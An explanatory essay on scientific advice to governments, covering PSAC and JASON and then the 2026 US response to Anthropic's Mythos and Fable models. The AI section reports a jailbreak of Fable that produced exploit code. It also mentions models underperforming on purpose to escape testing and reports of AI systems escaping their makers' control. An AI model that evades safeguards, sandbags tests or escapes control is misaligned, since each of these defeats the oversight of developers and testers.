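PSAC worked through small panels, which could draw on outside consultants. PSAC's secret list of its work over its first 18 months has 37 entries (President's Science Advisory Committee, 1959). One panel visited the contractor building the Titan missile. Another studied defence against submarines for nine months, then sent its findings to the navy for comment. Killian's staff wrote a paper on disputed items in the defence budget, which went to the president and his budget director. A panel on nuclear-powered aircraft reported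 that nobody could yet build one that met the Air Force's requirements.

Presidents rarely get independent advice from departments that want funding. Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974) describes PSAC's main function as giving independent advice to check the "sometimes self-serving" recommendations of government agencies. Eisenhower held a similar view. Shortly before he died, he told Killian that his scientists, unlike most groups he had dealt with in the capital, seemed to have come "to help the country" and not themselves.

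The advisers were less disinterested about science itself, as the historian Alex Roland points out in his introduction to Lester's *The Papers of the President's Science Advisory Committee, 1957-1961* (1986). They could criticize the Air Force's budget as outsiders, but not the budget for physics. In 1959, for example, a panel recommended building a large new particle accelerator at Stanford University, and Eisenhower approved it.

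### Could anyone detect a secret nuclear test?

When Eisenhower raised the idea of a treaty to stop nuclear tests in 1955, he heard only from opponents, including Lewis Strauss, Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who had all pressed for the hydrogen bomb. By 1957 he badly wanted such a treaty, and PSAC gave him a second opinion.

In January 1958 he ordered a study of whether the United States could detect Soviet tests and what each country would lose by stopping its own. Bethe led a working group with members from PSAC, the CIA, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. It reported in March and made no recommendations. PSAC then met for three days at an air base in Puerto Rico to decide what to advise. With one dissenting vote, it advised the United States to finish its current series of tests and then seek a ban. American weapons were better than Soviet ones, and PSAC thought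 a ban would preserve that lead for at least several years.

Splitting the work this way let officials who opposed a ban help establish the facts without having to endorse the advice. But Bethe, who led the technical study, favoured a ban, so the two stages were not completely separate.

The two sides in the Cold War then agreed to let experts examine how to detect nuclear tests before diplomats discussed a treaty. The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, according to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. James Fisk, a PSAC member who worked for Bell Laboratories, led the Americans. Aircraft can collect radioactive debris from explosions in the air, but an underground explosion may leave nothing to collect, so the experts had to rely mainly on seismographs, which record shaking in the ground.

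An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every seismograph should be a push away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations first record a push and others a pull. If even one station clearly records a pull, the event was an earthquake. The method cannot prove that an event was an explosion, because an earthquake may happen to push towards all the stations that recorded it. With a small event, the first movement may also be too faint to distinguish from the ordinary trembling of the ground.

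The experts had measurements from only one underground nuclear test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion, which the United States carried out in Nevada in September 1957. They had to use these to estimate the signals from larger explosions in other kinds of rock, although they could not tell from a single test how quickly signals grow with the size of the explosion. They still agreed that a control system was "technically feasible", subject to the limits in their report (Barth, 1998, *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*).

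Those limits were large. *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, a December 1958 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes the experts' estimate that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on land would look the same as deep five-kiloton explosions. Inspectors would have to visit some of the sites to find out what had happened.

In October, just before the diplomats met, the United States carried out more underground tests in a series called Hardtack II. An Air Force analysis of the recordings indicated that the Geneva conclusions needed substantial revision. At Killian's suggestion, the Defense Department asked a panel of senior seismologists to examine the data, and on 5 January 1959 PSAC issued a statement through the White House based on the panel's findings. Fisk told senior officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than the Rainier data, according to the State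 Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

A small error in the expected signal can greatly change the estimated number of doubtful events. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. Suppose a five-kiloton explosion registers 0.3 units lower than the experts expected. About twice as many earthquakes occur at that magnitude (10^0.3 ≈ 2), so an estimate of 100 doubtful events a year becomes 200.

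Suppose also that inspectors can visit 20 randomly chosen sites a year and always recognise a test when they visit the right place.

| Doubtful events in a year | Chance that one secret test escapes inspection | Chance that all of five secret tests escape |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 32% |
| 200 | 90% | 59% |

A country planning a series of tests would probably be caught in the first case but probably not in the second. Whether either risk is acceptable depends on how much a few secret tests would help that country, which seismologists cannot determine.

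Killian appointed another panel to repair the system. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* describes the panel's task as finding ways to improve detection without adding more manned stations. While the panel worked, opponents of a ban found a new objection. In March 1959 Albert Latter and three colleagues at RAND published a way to hide a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which would muffle the shock. PSAC's experts concluded that hiding a large test this way would be very expensive, but the committee did not try to judge whether the expense would stop anyone.

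When Soviet and American scientists met again to discuss the technical problems, they disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and how to interpret the data. Supporters of a ban had hoped that experts could settle the facts and leave the rest to diplomats. The first agreement had lasted partly because the scientists had so little evidence to interpret.

The episode made it easier to dismiss scientists who said a test ban was workable, and it divided PSAC's members. But the experts had published the weakness of their method, and PSAC announced within five months that the estimate had been too hopeful. Eisenhower does not seem to have held it against the committee. When the chemist George Kistiakowsky replaced Killian in July 1959, the president told him that a ban was still a priority.

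Eisenhower never got a test-ban treaty. On 1 May 1960, two weeks before he was to meet the Soviet leader in Paris, the Soviet Union shot down a U-2, and the talks collapsed. Killian and Land had persuaded Eisenhower to build the aircraft, and its loss contributed to the failure of the policy that PSAC had advised. In 1963 the two countries and Britain banned tests in the air, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, and Richards and Zavales write that seismic methods for detecting them still seemed inadequate.

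### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 President Kennedy had less than two weeks to get Soviet nuclear missiles out of Cuba without starting a war. This would be the best test of whether PSAC could help in an emergency, but neither Rigden nor Roland describes the committee taking part. Their histories are short, so it may still have had a role. Kennedy often consulted his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and Roland notes that the president preferred dealing with individuals to staff work. Kennedy could have asked a scientist for help without involving a committee.

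The scientists' clearest contribution to the crisis came eight years earlier, since a U-2 took the photographs that revealed the missiles.

Under Eisenhower, PSAC answered some requests within weeks. In April 1958, officials asked for scientific proposals to take to a possible summit meeting, and a special panel took four weeks to respond. That August, the State Department asked for comments on plans to cooperate with the Soviet Union in space, and the committee replied in 12 days. This was quick for part-time advisers, but Kennedy would have needed answers much faster. A president who wants technical advice within hours has to rely on people who have already studied the problem.

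### How the committee lost its president

Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded Kennedy in 1963, thought PSAC elitist, and he liked it less after some members spoke out against the Vietnam War. Nixon also made little use of it. The committee had changed too. David Beckler, its executive officer, thought the original members had worked as an unusually effective team, but as social scientists, medical researchers and people from industry joined, others came to see it as a collection of specialists. Wider expertise may have helped with new subjects, but it made the committee less able to give a president unified advice.

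Missile defence became one of the main disagreements between the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) and the White House. PSAC had been studying the subject since January 1958. Its *Report of the AICBM Panel* (1959) lists the people the panel's experts heard from, including Bell Telephone Laboratories, which was developing the Nike-Zeus defensive missile, and Air Force teams working on how to get American missiles past such defences. The panel could therefore compare the claims of people developing missile defences with those of people trying to defeat them.

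Decoys were the main difficulty for missile defense. Above the atmosphere, no air slows light objects, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If an attacker releases nine convincing balloons with each warhead, the defender must tell them apart or fire at all ten, and interceptors cost much more than balloons. In 1959 the panel advised that dispersing, hiding and hardening American forces would be a cheaper and more reliable way to protect them until at least 1965.

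In March 1968 Bethe and Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who also served on PSAC, explained the problem in *Scientific American*. Garwin's *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"* describes the article as a public summary of the physics they had worked on in PSAC's panels. After Nixon took office in 1969 and backed a new system, PSAC continued to question whether missile defence would work.

### Garwin and the supersonic airliner

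In 1963 the government decided to help pay for a supersonic airliner, despite early doubts that it made economic sense. The aircraft industry, the aviation agencies and the Air Force wanted one. *Advice and Dissent* says they feared that Soviet or Anglo-French competitors would dominate the market and damage American prestige.

Nixon asked for a review of the airliner soon after taking office. Garwin led it and reported in March 1969. When Henry Reuss, a member of the House of Representatives, asked for the report, the White House refused to release it. DuBridge, now Nixon's science adviser, wrote to Reuss in April 1970 that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the report was "highly critical" of the airliner. *Advice and Dissent* concludes that DuBridge chose his wording to deceive Reuss about what Garwin's group had found.

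Garwin, an ordinary member of PSAC, testified to Congress against the airliner, and in 1971 Congress stopped funding it. PSAC's chairman, DuBridge, was defending the administration, although Rigden writes that the chairman publicly denounced the airliner.

Many people close to presidents thought Garwin had broken an essential rule. A president needs to hear doubts about a project before he decides, and he will not share his plans with someone who may later use them against him. If advisers campaign, he can stop consulting them or choose only people who already agree with him. Their access also gives them an unfair advantage in public debate, because listeners may assume they know secret facts that their opponents cannot answer. Eisenhower trusted his scientists largely because they stayed out of politics. The historian Christopher Capozzola told MIT that Killian believed in advising people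 on their options and not taking the credit.

However, Congress had to vote on the money, and members depended on the government for much of their technical information. If everyone who knew the report's contents had kept quiet, members would have voted with a false idea of what the president's own experts thought. Garwin could discuss the aircraft's noise and costs from public information without revealing what anyone had said to Nixon. He also had no vote, so elected representatives could hear him, question him and still decide to build the aircraft.

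Advisers have the strongest case for speaking publicly when officials have misrepresented their advice, as DuBridge did, and a weaker one when a president has merely rejected it. By that standard, the article on missile defence is harder to defend than the testimony, although Garwin and Bethe kept to physics that other scientists could check. Publishing the technical findings but keeping the recommendations private would have avoided much of the conflict over the airliner, because Congress would have had the facts and the president would still have had confidential advice.

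In early 1973 Nixon abolished both PSAC and the science office that supported it. He gave some of the adviser's duties to Guyford Stever, who already had a full-time job running the National Science Foundation. Rigden treats the disputes over missile defence and the airliner as the breaking point. They probably hardened Nixon's view, but he abolished PSAC almost two years after Congress stopped the airliner, and he had never relied on the committee. If Garwin had kept silent, PSAC might have survived in name without regaining its influence. Congress restored a White House science office in 1976, but later presidents have been reluctant to bring back PSAC in its old form.

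### JASON and the bombing of North Vietnam

JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, began work in 1960. Its members kept their university jobs and spent two months each summer on secret studies for the Pentagon and other agencies. Unlike the president's science advisers, the group had no office near the president, so a new president had less reason to notice it.

By 1966 American aircraft had been bombing North Vietnam for more than a year, partly to stop it from sending troops and supplies to the war in the South. With the support of Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, JASON scientists spent that summer studying the results. They found that the bombing had no measurable effect on the North's ability to support the fighting at its existing level. North Vietnam had little industry to destroy, and its forces in the South needed few supplies from outside.

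The head of the Defense Department's intelligence agency also had doubts about the bombing. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, from the department's secret history of the war, records that he had already given an appraisal "with few bright spots". The Joint Chiefs were proposing to attack the North's fuel stores at about the same time. The scientists' study gave McNamara an outside opinion to set against the Chiefs' plans, but secrecy kept it from most of Congress. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's staff study of the same question, *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), appeared six years later, after someone had leaked the Pentagon's history to newspapers.

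The scientists proposed a barrier of sensors and mines as an alternative. Seymour Deitchman, an engineer who worked with them, writes in *An Insider's Account* that they first had to work out how the Ho Chi Minh trail operated, which he thinks nobody had done before. The trail was the network of routes that carried troops and supplies through Laos. Freeman Dyson, who had worked in Bomber Command's research section and later joined JASON, said that a separate group called JASON East did the barrier work.

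Aircraft would drop microphones and vibration detectors along the routes. When a truck passed, the devices would send a radio signal, and controllers would direct bombers to the spot. The military built much of this system and used it under the name Igloo White to attack trucks in Laos, but supplies continued to reach the South. The scientists had proposed the system as a replacement for bombing the North, yet the government kept bombing the North while the system was being set up. McNamara had adopted their invention but was unable, or perhaps unwilling, to end the bombing it was meant to replace.

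### The study of nuclear weapons in Vietnam

In the spring of 1966 Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official suggest that the United States could "toss in a nuke" now and then to keep its opponents guessing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*. Appalled, Dyson and three colleagues, Steven Weinberg, Robert Gomer and Courtenay Wright, decided to study what nuclear weapons could do in Vietnam. Deitchman remembers so much talk of nuclear weapons around the Pentagon that he thinks officials may have raised the subject themselves.

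Dyson, Gomer and two colleagues finished the resulting study, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, in March 1967. The GAC had called the hydrogen bomb a weapon of genocide, but they made their case almost entirely in military terms. They examined what the weapons could do to the enemy, then what the enemy could do with similar weapons, working out attacks on a helicopter park at An Khe and the harbour at Da Nang. American forces depended on large, crowded bases, while their opponents were scattered through the countryside, so a nuclear war could easily hurt the Americans more.

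Kucia's *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam* reports that the scientists concluded that using tactical nuclear weapons would bring no military advantage that justified the political harm. The Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* quotes their warning that the political effects would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic". An official who did not share the scientists' moral horror could still accept this argument.

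POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats* quotes Deitchman as saying that, to his knowledge, talk of using nuclear weapons in the war stopped after the study. He was well placed to hear such talk but would not have heard all of it. There is also little sign that Johnson was close to using nuclear weapons, so the study may have discouraged an idea that officials would have rejected anyway. Because the study remained secret until 2003, the scientists could not use it to influence anyone outside the government.

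### Who pays JASON?

JASON has outlasted PSAC by more than half a century, but it depends on agencies willing to pay for its studies. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wanted to add members of its own choosing. JASON refused, and DARPA withdrew its money. Choosing its own members protected JASON's independence, but it could keep doing so only because another Pentagon office took over the funding.

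In March 2019 the Pentagon decided not to renew its main contract with the JASON advisory panel. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) reports that members of Congress learned of the decision at a hearing on 9 April. Later that month, the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons gave JASON a contract to the end of January 2020 (*Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure*, Physics World, 2019). In a letter quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2019), members of both parties warned that cancellation could damage national security and asked for a permanent home for the group.

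JASON continued working after that contract ended, and the National Science Foundation published a JASON report on research security in 2024. JASON's position in 2026 is less certain.

### The five questions

PSAC needs two columns because the same committee worked so differently under Eisenhower and Nixon.

| Question | PSAC under Eisenhower | PSAC under Nixon | JASON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access? | Yes. Killian met the president almost daily. | Little. Nixon rarely used the committee. | Not to the president. It reported to officials such as McNamara. |
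| Data access? | Excellent on American weapons. On underground tests, hardly any data existed. | Good enough for Garwin's review, which the White House then withheld from Congress. | Good. Members had clearances and studied secret records of the war. |
| A sponsor with power to act? | Eisenhower, who overruled his own departments. | None for advice against missile defence or the airliner. | McNamara for the barrier, but he did not use it to replace the bombing. |
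| Quick tests against results? | Few. New explosions corrected the Geneva estimate within five months. | Few. Neither the airliner nor the missile defence was in service. | Yes for the bombing, from its results. None for nuclear weapons. |
| An independent check? | PSAC checked the departments, and a panel of seismologists checked the Geneva estimate. | Garwin's group checked the airliner, but nobody had to answer its findings. | JASON checked the military's claims, but no outsider could check its secret studies. |

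## Who advised the White House when dangerous AI models appeared in 2026?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public because it was so good at hacking. President Trump's officials had spent 15 months removing controls on AI, and they had to judge how dangerous the model was. The people who understood Mythos best worked for Anthropic. The government's testers worked in a small centre in the Commerce Department, several layers below the president.

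### Mythos and the government's testers

CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts Anthropic's claim that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Such flaws are called zero-day vulnerabilities, and they have no patches because the software's makers do not know about them. Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws before attackers do, so Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations under a scheme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI soon offered a similar model to its own selected group. Federal agencies had to ask the companies for access.

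Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives to discuss how Mythos might affect their industry.

The Commerce Department already had a unit for testing such models. The Biden administration had created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and Trump's officials renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The journalist Sharon Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May, some of them on unreleased models. Congress had approved up to $10 million for CAISI in January.

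CAISI had trouble keeping a director. In April the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and dismissed him within days. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of his appointment. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* mentions another explanation for his dismissal, the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

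Burns would have been judging his former employer's products, which was a reasonable objection to him. But so few companies build frontier models that excluding their former staff would rule out many of the best-qualified candidates. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official and then a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported on 5 May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in 2024 and since renegotiated them. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed its web page on the new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer.

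### The order of 2 June

Trump's advisers disagreed about what to do next. Kevin Hassett, head of the National Economic Council, said on television that companies should release models only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Other officials wanted the government to see new models first without having the power to block them, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

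Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but pulled out hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says he reportedly did so after David Sacks raised concerns. Sacks had been Trump's chief adviser on AI but had left earlier in the year to join the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. If the report is right, a man who no longer ran AI policy could still stop an order that several departments had prepared, which Snow would have called court politics. CSIS also mentions opposition from technology executives and other senior advisers, so Sacks's concerns may not have been decisive on their own.

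Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials had 60 days to design a voluntary process, which would work like this:

1. A developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects secret government networks, decides. The decision rests on a classified test of the model's hacking ability.
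3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that banks or power companies, for example, can start repairing their systems early.

The draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a company planned to give a model to banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September. But officials could not use the order to delay either date, because it ruled out any compulsory licence.

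CSIS complained that the order put the offices with the most technical expertise in consulting roles. That is true of a new clearinghouse for software flaws, which the Treasury leads, but less true of the testing process. The Treasury shares the lead on testing with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, and the NSA's director decides which models the process covers.

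More strikingly, the order does not mention CAISI, and it lists CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, only among those to consult. The classified test measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the report, which named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials responsible. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Some officials thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

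### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June, the day the Journal's report appeared, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners and made Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, available to the public.

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Amazon took its concerns to Bessent, although he did not oversee AI testing. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter banning all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic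 could not check its customers' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Ten days earlier, Trump had promised not to use his order to create a licensing system. The promise covered only that order, and the Commerce Department used its separate power over exports. Axios thought this amounted to a licensing system anyway.

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific reason for the ban. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, it said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

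Officials and Anthropic judged the danger differently. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Officials feared that hostile users could do the same. Anthropic argued that a jailbreak matters only if it gives attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

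Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to the other models could repeat the comparison. A similarly easy test settled the argument over radio beams in 1940. Neither Anthropic's nor Axios' account shows whether anyone in government ran the comparison before Lutnick signed the letter.

Even with this comparison, a cautious official might reasonably have worried that one small hole in Fable's safeguards meant there were larger ones, since those safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic itself thought that somebody would probably find a "universal" jailbreak one day, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, though no tester had yet found one for Fable.

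The Commerce Department relaxed the ban in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American users, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the department's letter did not change the restrictions on Fable. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

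By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique Amazon had found. The company said it worked in over 99 per cent of cases, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63). Anthropic said that any answers that got through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and it could also watch for repeated attempts. Officials therefore need to know what gets through as well as how often. The filter also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

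CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reported that they agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers did think that of the old safeguards, the case for the ban is weaker. But the public learned the government's technical verdict only from Anthropic, whose product the government was testing, and could not see what else the researchers had found.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the outcome differently, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Both sides could claim success, since the government got a tighter filter and Anthropic got its models back. Amazon's warning led to a shutdown within three days of the release. People still disagree about whether the danger justified the shutdown.

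Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to have its own staff work alongside the testers. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for jailbreaks, something officials had lacked on 12 June. The scale would rate each jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do to use it, and how easily others could discover it.

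### Who had the knowledge and who had influence

In mid-June Axios described who was running AI policy in the White House "for now". The table combines its account with the other evidence.

| Person or organisation | Technical knowledge | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Had CAISI in his department | Signed the export letter and stood next to Trump at a press conference during the G7 summit |
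| Scott Bessent, treasury secretary | No direct role in testing AI | Heard Amazon's warning and appeared at the same press conference |
| Susie Wiles, White House chief of staff | Not usually involved in AI policy | Took up Bessent's worries about banks and helped reopen talks with Anthropic |
| Sean Cairncross, National Cyber Director | Held technical meetings, but his head of policy was leaving | His office reportedly led much of the drafting of the June order |
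| CAISI, under Chris Fall | More than 40 evaluations by May | Held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick negotiated at the summit |
| David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, White House AI advisers | Came from Silicon Valley | Sacks had stepped back and Krishnan was about to leave |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon | Knew the models and had found the jailbreak | Dealt directly with senior officials |

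The claim about Cairncross's office comes from Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* It also reports that Wiles pushed for a voluntary approach. Axios saw Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as carrying on the work of Sacks and Krishnan. Axios's list did not include Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, though Anthropic said his office had taken part in talks about the June order.

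So the officials closest to Trump did not test the models themselves. That need not be a problem if they receive the testers' findings intact, and Lutnick could have asked Fall directly. The published accounts do not show how often he did, or what Fall advised.

Unnamed sources told Axios that the dispute with Anthropic had deepened a clash between Bessent and Cairncross. Reportedly, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, responded that the president's team, "including Secretary Bessent and Sean Cairncross, is working closely together". Cairncross's office did not reply.

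Huston's statement contradicts the general picture but addresses neither complaint. Both complaints are plausible given what the two men are known to have done. Bessent had called in the bankers and heard from Amazon. This was unusual work for a treasury secretary, but banks were an obvious target and he had moved early. Cairncross was responsible for cybersecurity across the government and could expect to co-ordinate the response. The Journal described the June order as a win for both men, so they were not opposed on everything.

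### A framework that few could read

In its notes on the order, the Congressional Research Service calculated that the testing framework was due on 1 August. A White House official told CBS News on 3 August that it was finished (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day, officials discussed it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

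That same day, three unnamed sources said in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. CBS News found it still unpublished on 10 September, the day after ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), in which a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release it.

There are good reasons to keep the government's test and its raw results secret. If a model finds a flaw in hospital software, publishing the details before engineers repair it would help attackers. A developer who knew the exact test questions could train a model to do well on them without making it safer, or to do badly so that it escapes the process.

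Those reasons are weaker grounds for hiding the framework itself. Axios expected it to cover matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and protection against insiders. An attacker would learn little from the rules for choosing trusted partners, but companies outside the talks and allied governments that want early access need to know those rules.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, made a similar distinction when he asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish again. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, praises the NSA's expertise and accepts the need to protect American technology from theft, but asks that CAISI publish "to the extent possible" because its work helps other researchers. It also points out that CAISI had published security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that American businesses could use this information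 to avoid unsafe products. Withholding all of CAISI's reports therefore protects some foreign developers from criticism too.

### The move towards the White House

In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact. The pact, called the Accord on Super Intelligence, includes six developers (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Trump met company leaders at the White House on 29 September and soon afterwards announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

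Four officials lead the Force, including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no legal authority. Its job is to carry out the accord, and Clayton may let the companies set up their own body to write safety and security standards. Such a body would have plenty of technical knowledge but could not independently check the companies that ran it.

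CAISI was also renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 8 November an Associated Press story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two former government officials, who stayed anonymous because they feared reprisals against current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

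Other facts in the story do not depend on those two sources. Fall had resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute was also serving as the centre's acting director. The centre had stopped publishing its research. It had about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI.

Supporters of the new arrangement think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Eisenhower's advisers had much more influence once they worked in the White House, and an urgent warning from CAISSI would pass through fewer offices. The centre was never free of politics in the Commerce Department either, as Burns's dismissal showed.

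Critics worry that officials could alter or bury unwelcome findings to please the AI industry. ABC News gives no example of this, but secrecy would make it hard to detect because outsiders could not compare what the testers wrote with what the White House did. An informal arrangement is also worse than direct access. Killian had a title and regular meetings with the president, but CAISI's staff could end up answering the White House's questions without any right to raise their own, and they have no permanent director to demand that right.

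Trump has also asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks. The council could give him a second opinion, though Sacks joined it after helping to design the policies it would have to examine. A report also takes time, and in June the Commerce Department acted three days after Fable's release.

### The five questions

The middle column includes statements by named people and organisations, some of whom had a stake in the dispute.

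| Question | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access? | Lutnick and Bessent had it. The June order gave CAISI no role by name. | Sacks helped stop the May draft. A White House office asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. |
| Data access? | Good for CAISI, which tested unreleased models and Fable's safeguards, but only because companies agreed. Anthropic said it saw no written evidence from the government before the shutdown. | Amazon took its concerns to Bessent. |
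| A sponsor with power to act? | Lutnick could act, and did. CAISI lost two directors in 2026 and stopped publishing. | Cairncross was among those who told CAISI to stop. |
| Quick tests against results? | Yes. Anthropic compared Fable with weaker models, and CAISI tested the new filter before the controls ended. | Nothing on whether officials tested Amazon's claim before they acted. |
| An independent check? | CAISI could check the companies, but outsiders could not read its findings. | Critics fear political interference, without evidence so far that anyone has changed a finding. |

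## What machinery do other governments have for technical advice in an AI emergency?

In late 2026 the White House was still rearranging the officials who advise it on dangerous AI models. Britain has a written procedure for getting advice from scientists in any national emergency, and has used it for a nerve-agent attack, a nuclear accident in Japan, a volcanic ash cloud and two pandemics. It also has AISI, which tests frontier models but is not mentioned in the published guidance on scientific advice in emergencies.

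### How advice reaches British ministers

The UK government's *Amber Book* (2025), its manual for crises, leaves most emergencies to local services. The UK government's separate guidance on SAGE covers the scientists. Together they set out this sequence for a national emergency:

1. The department responsible for the subject takes the lead and gathers its own scientific advice. If no department is the obvious choice, the Cabinet Office, which co-ordinates the government's work, recommends one to the prime minister's office and can lead in the meantime.
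2. If the crisis is too large for one department, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister's office whether to convene COBR, a committee of ministers and officials that takes its name from the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms.
3. COBR decides whether it needs SAGE, and nobody else can activate it. But the government's chief scientific adviser can call a "precautionary" meeting if a risk is growing and COBR has not yet met.
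4. The chief scientific adviser usually chairs SAGE. The Government Office for Science, which supports the adviser, finds the experts and runs the meetings.
5. SAGE reviews the evidence, often through smaller groups, and agrees its advice.
6. The chief scientific adviser explains the advice to ministers at COBR. SAGE can also send written options to officials, who combine them with legal, logistical and intelligence advice.

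SAGE has no permanent members. Chief scientific advisers from government departments usually form the core, and academics and industry experts join them depending on the emergency. The guidance is to choose "the most appropriate, rather than the most accessible" experts. In an AI emergency, those experts might work for the company whose model is causing it.

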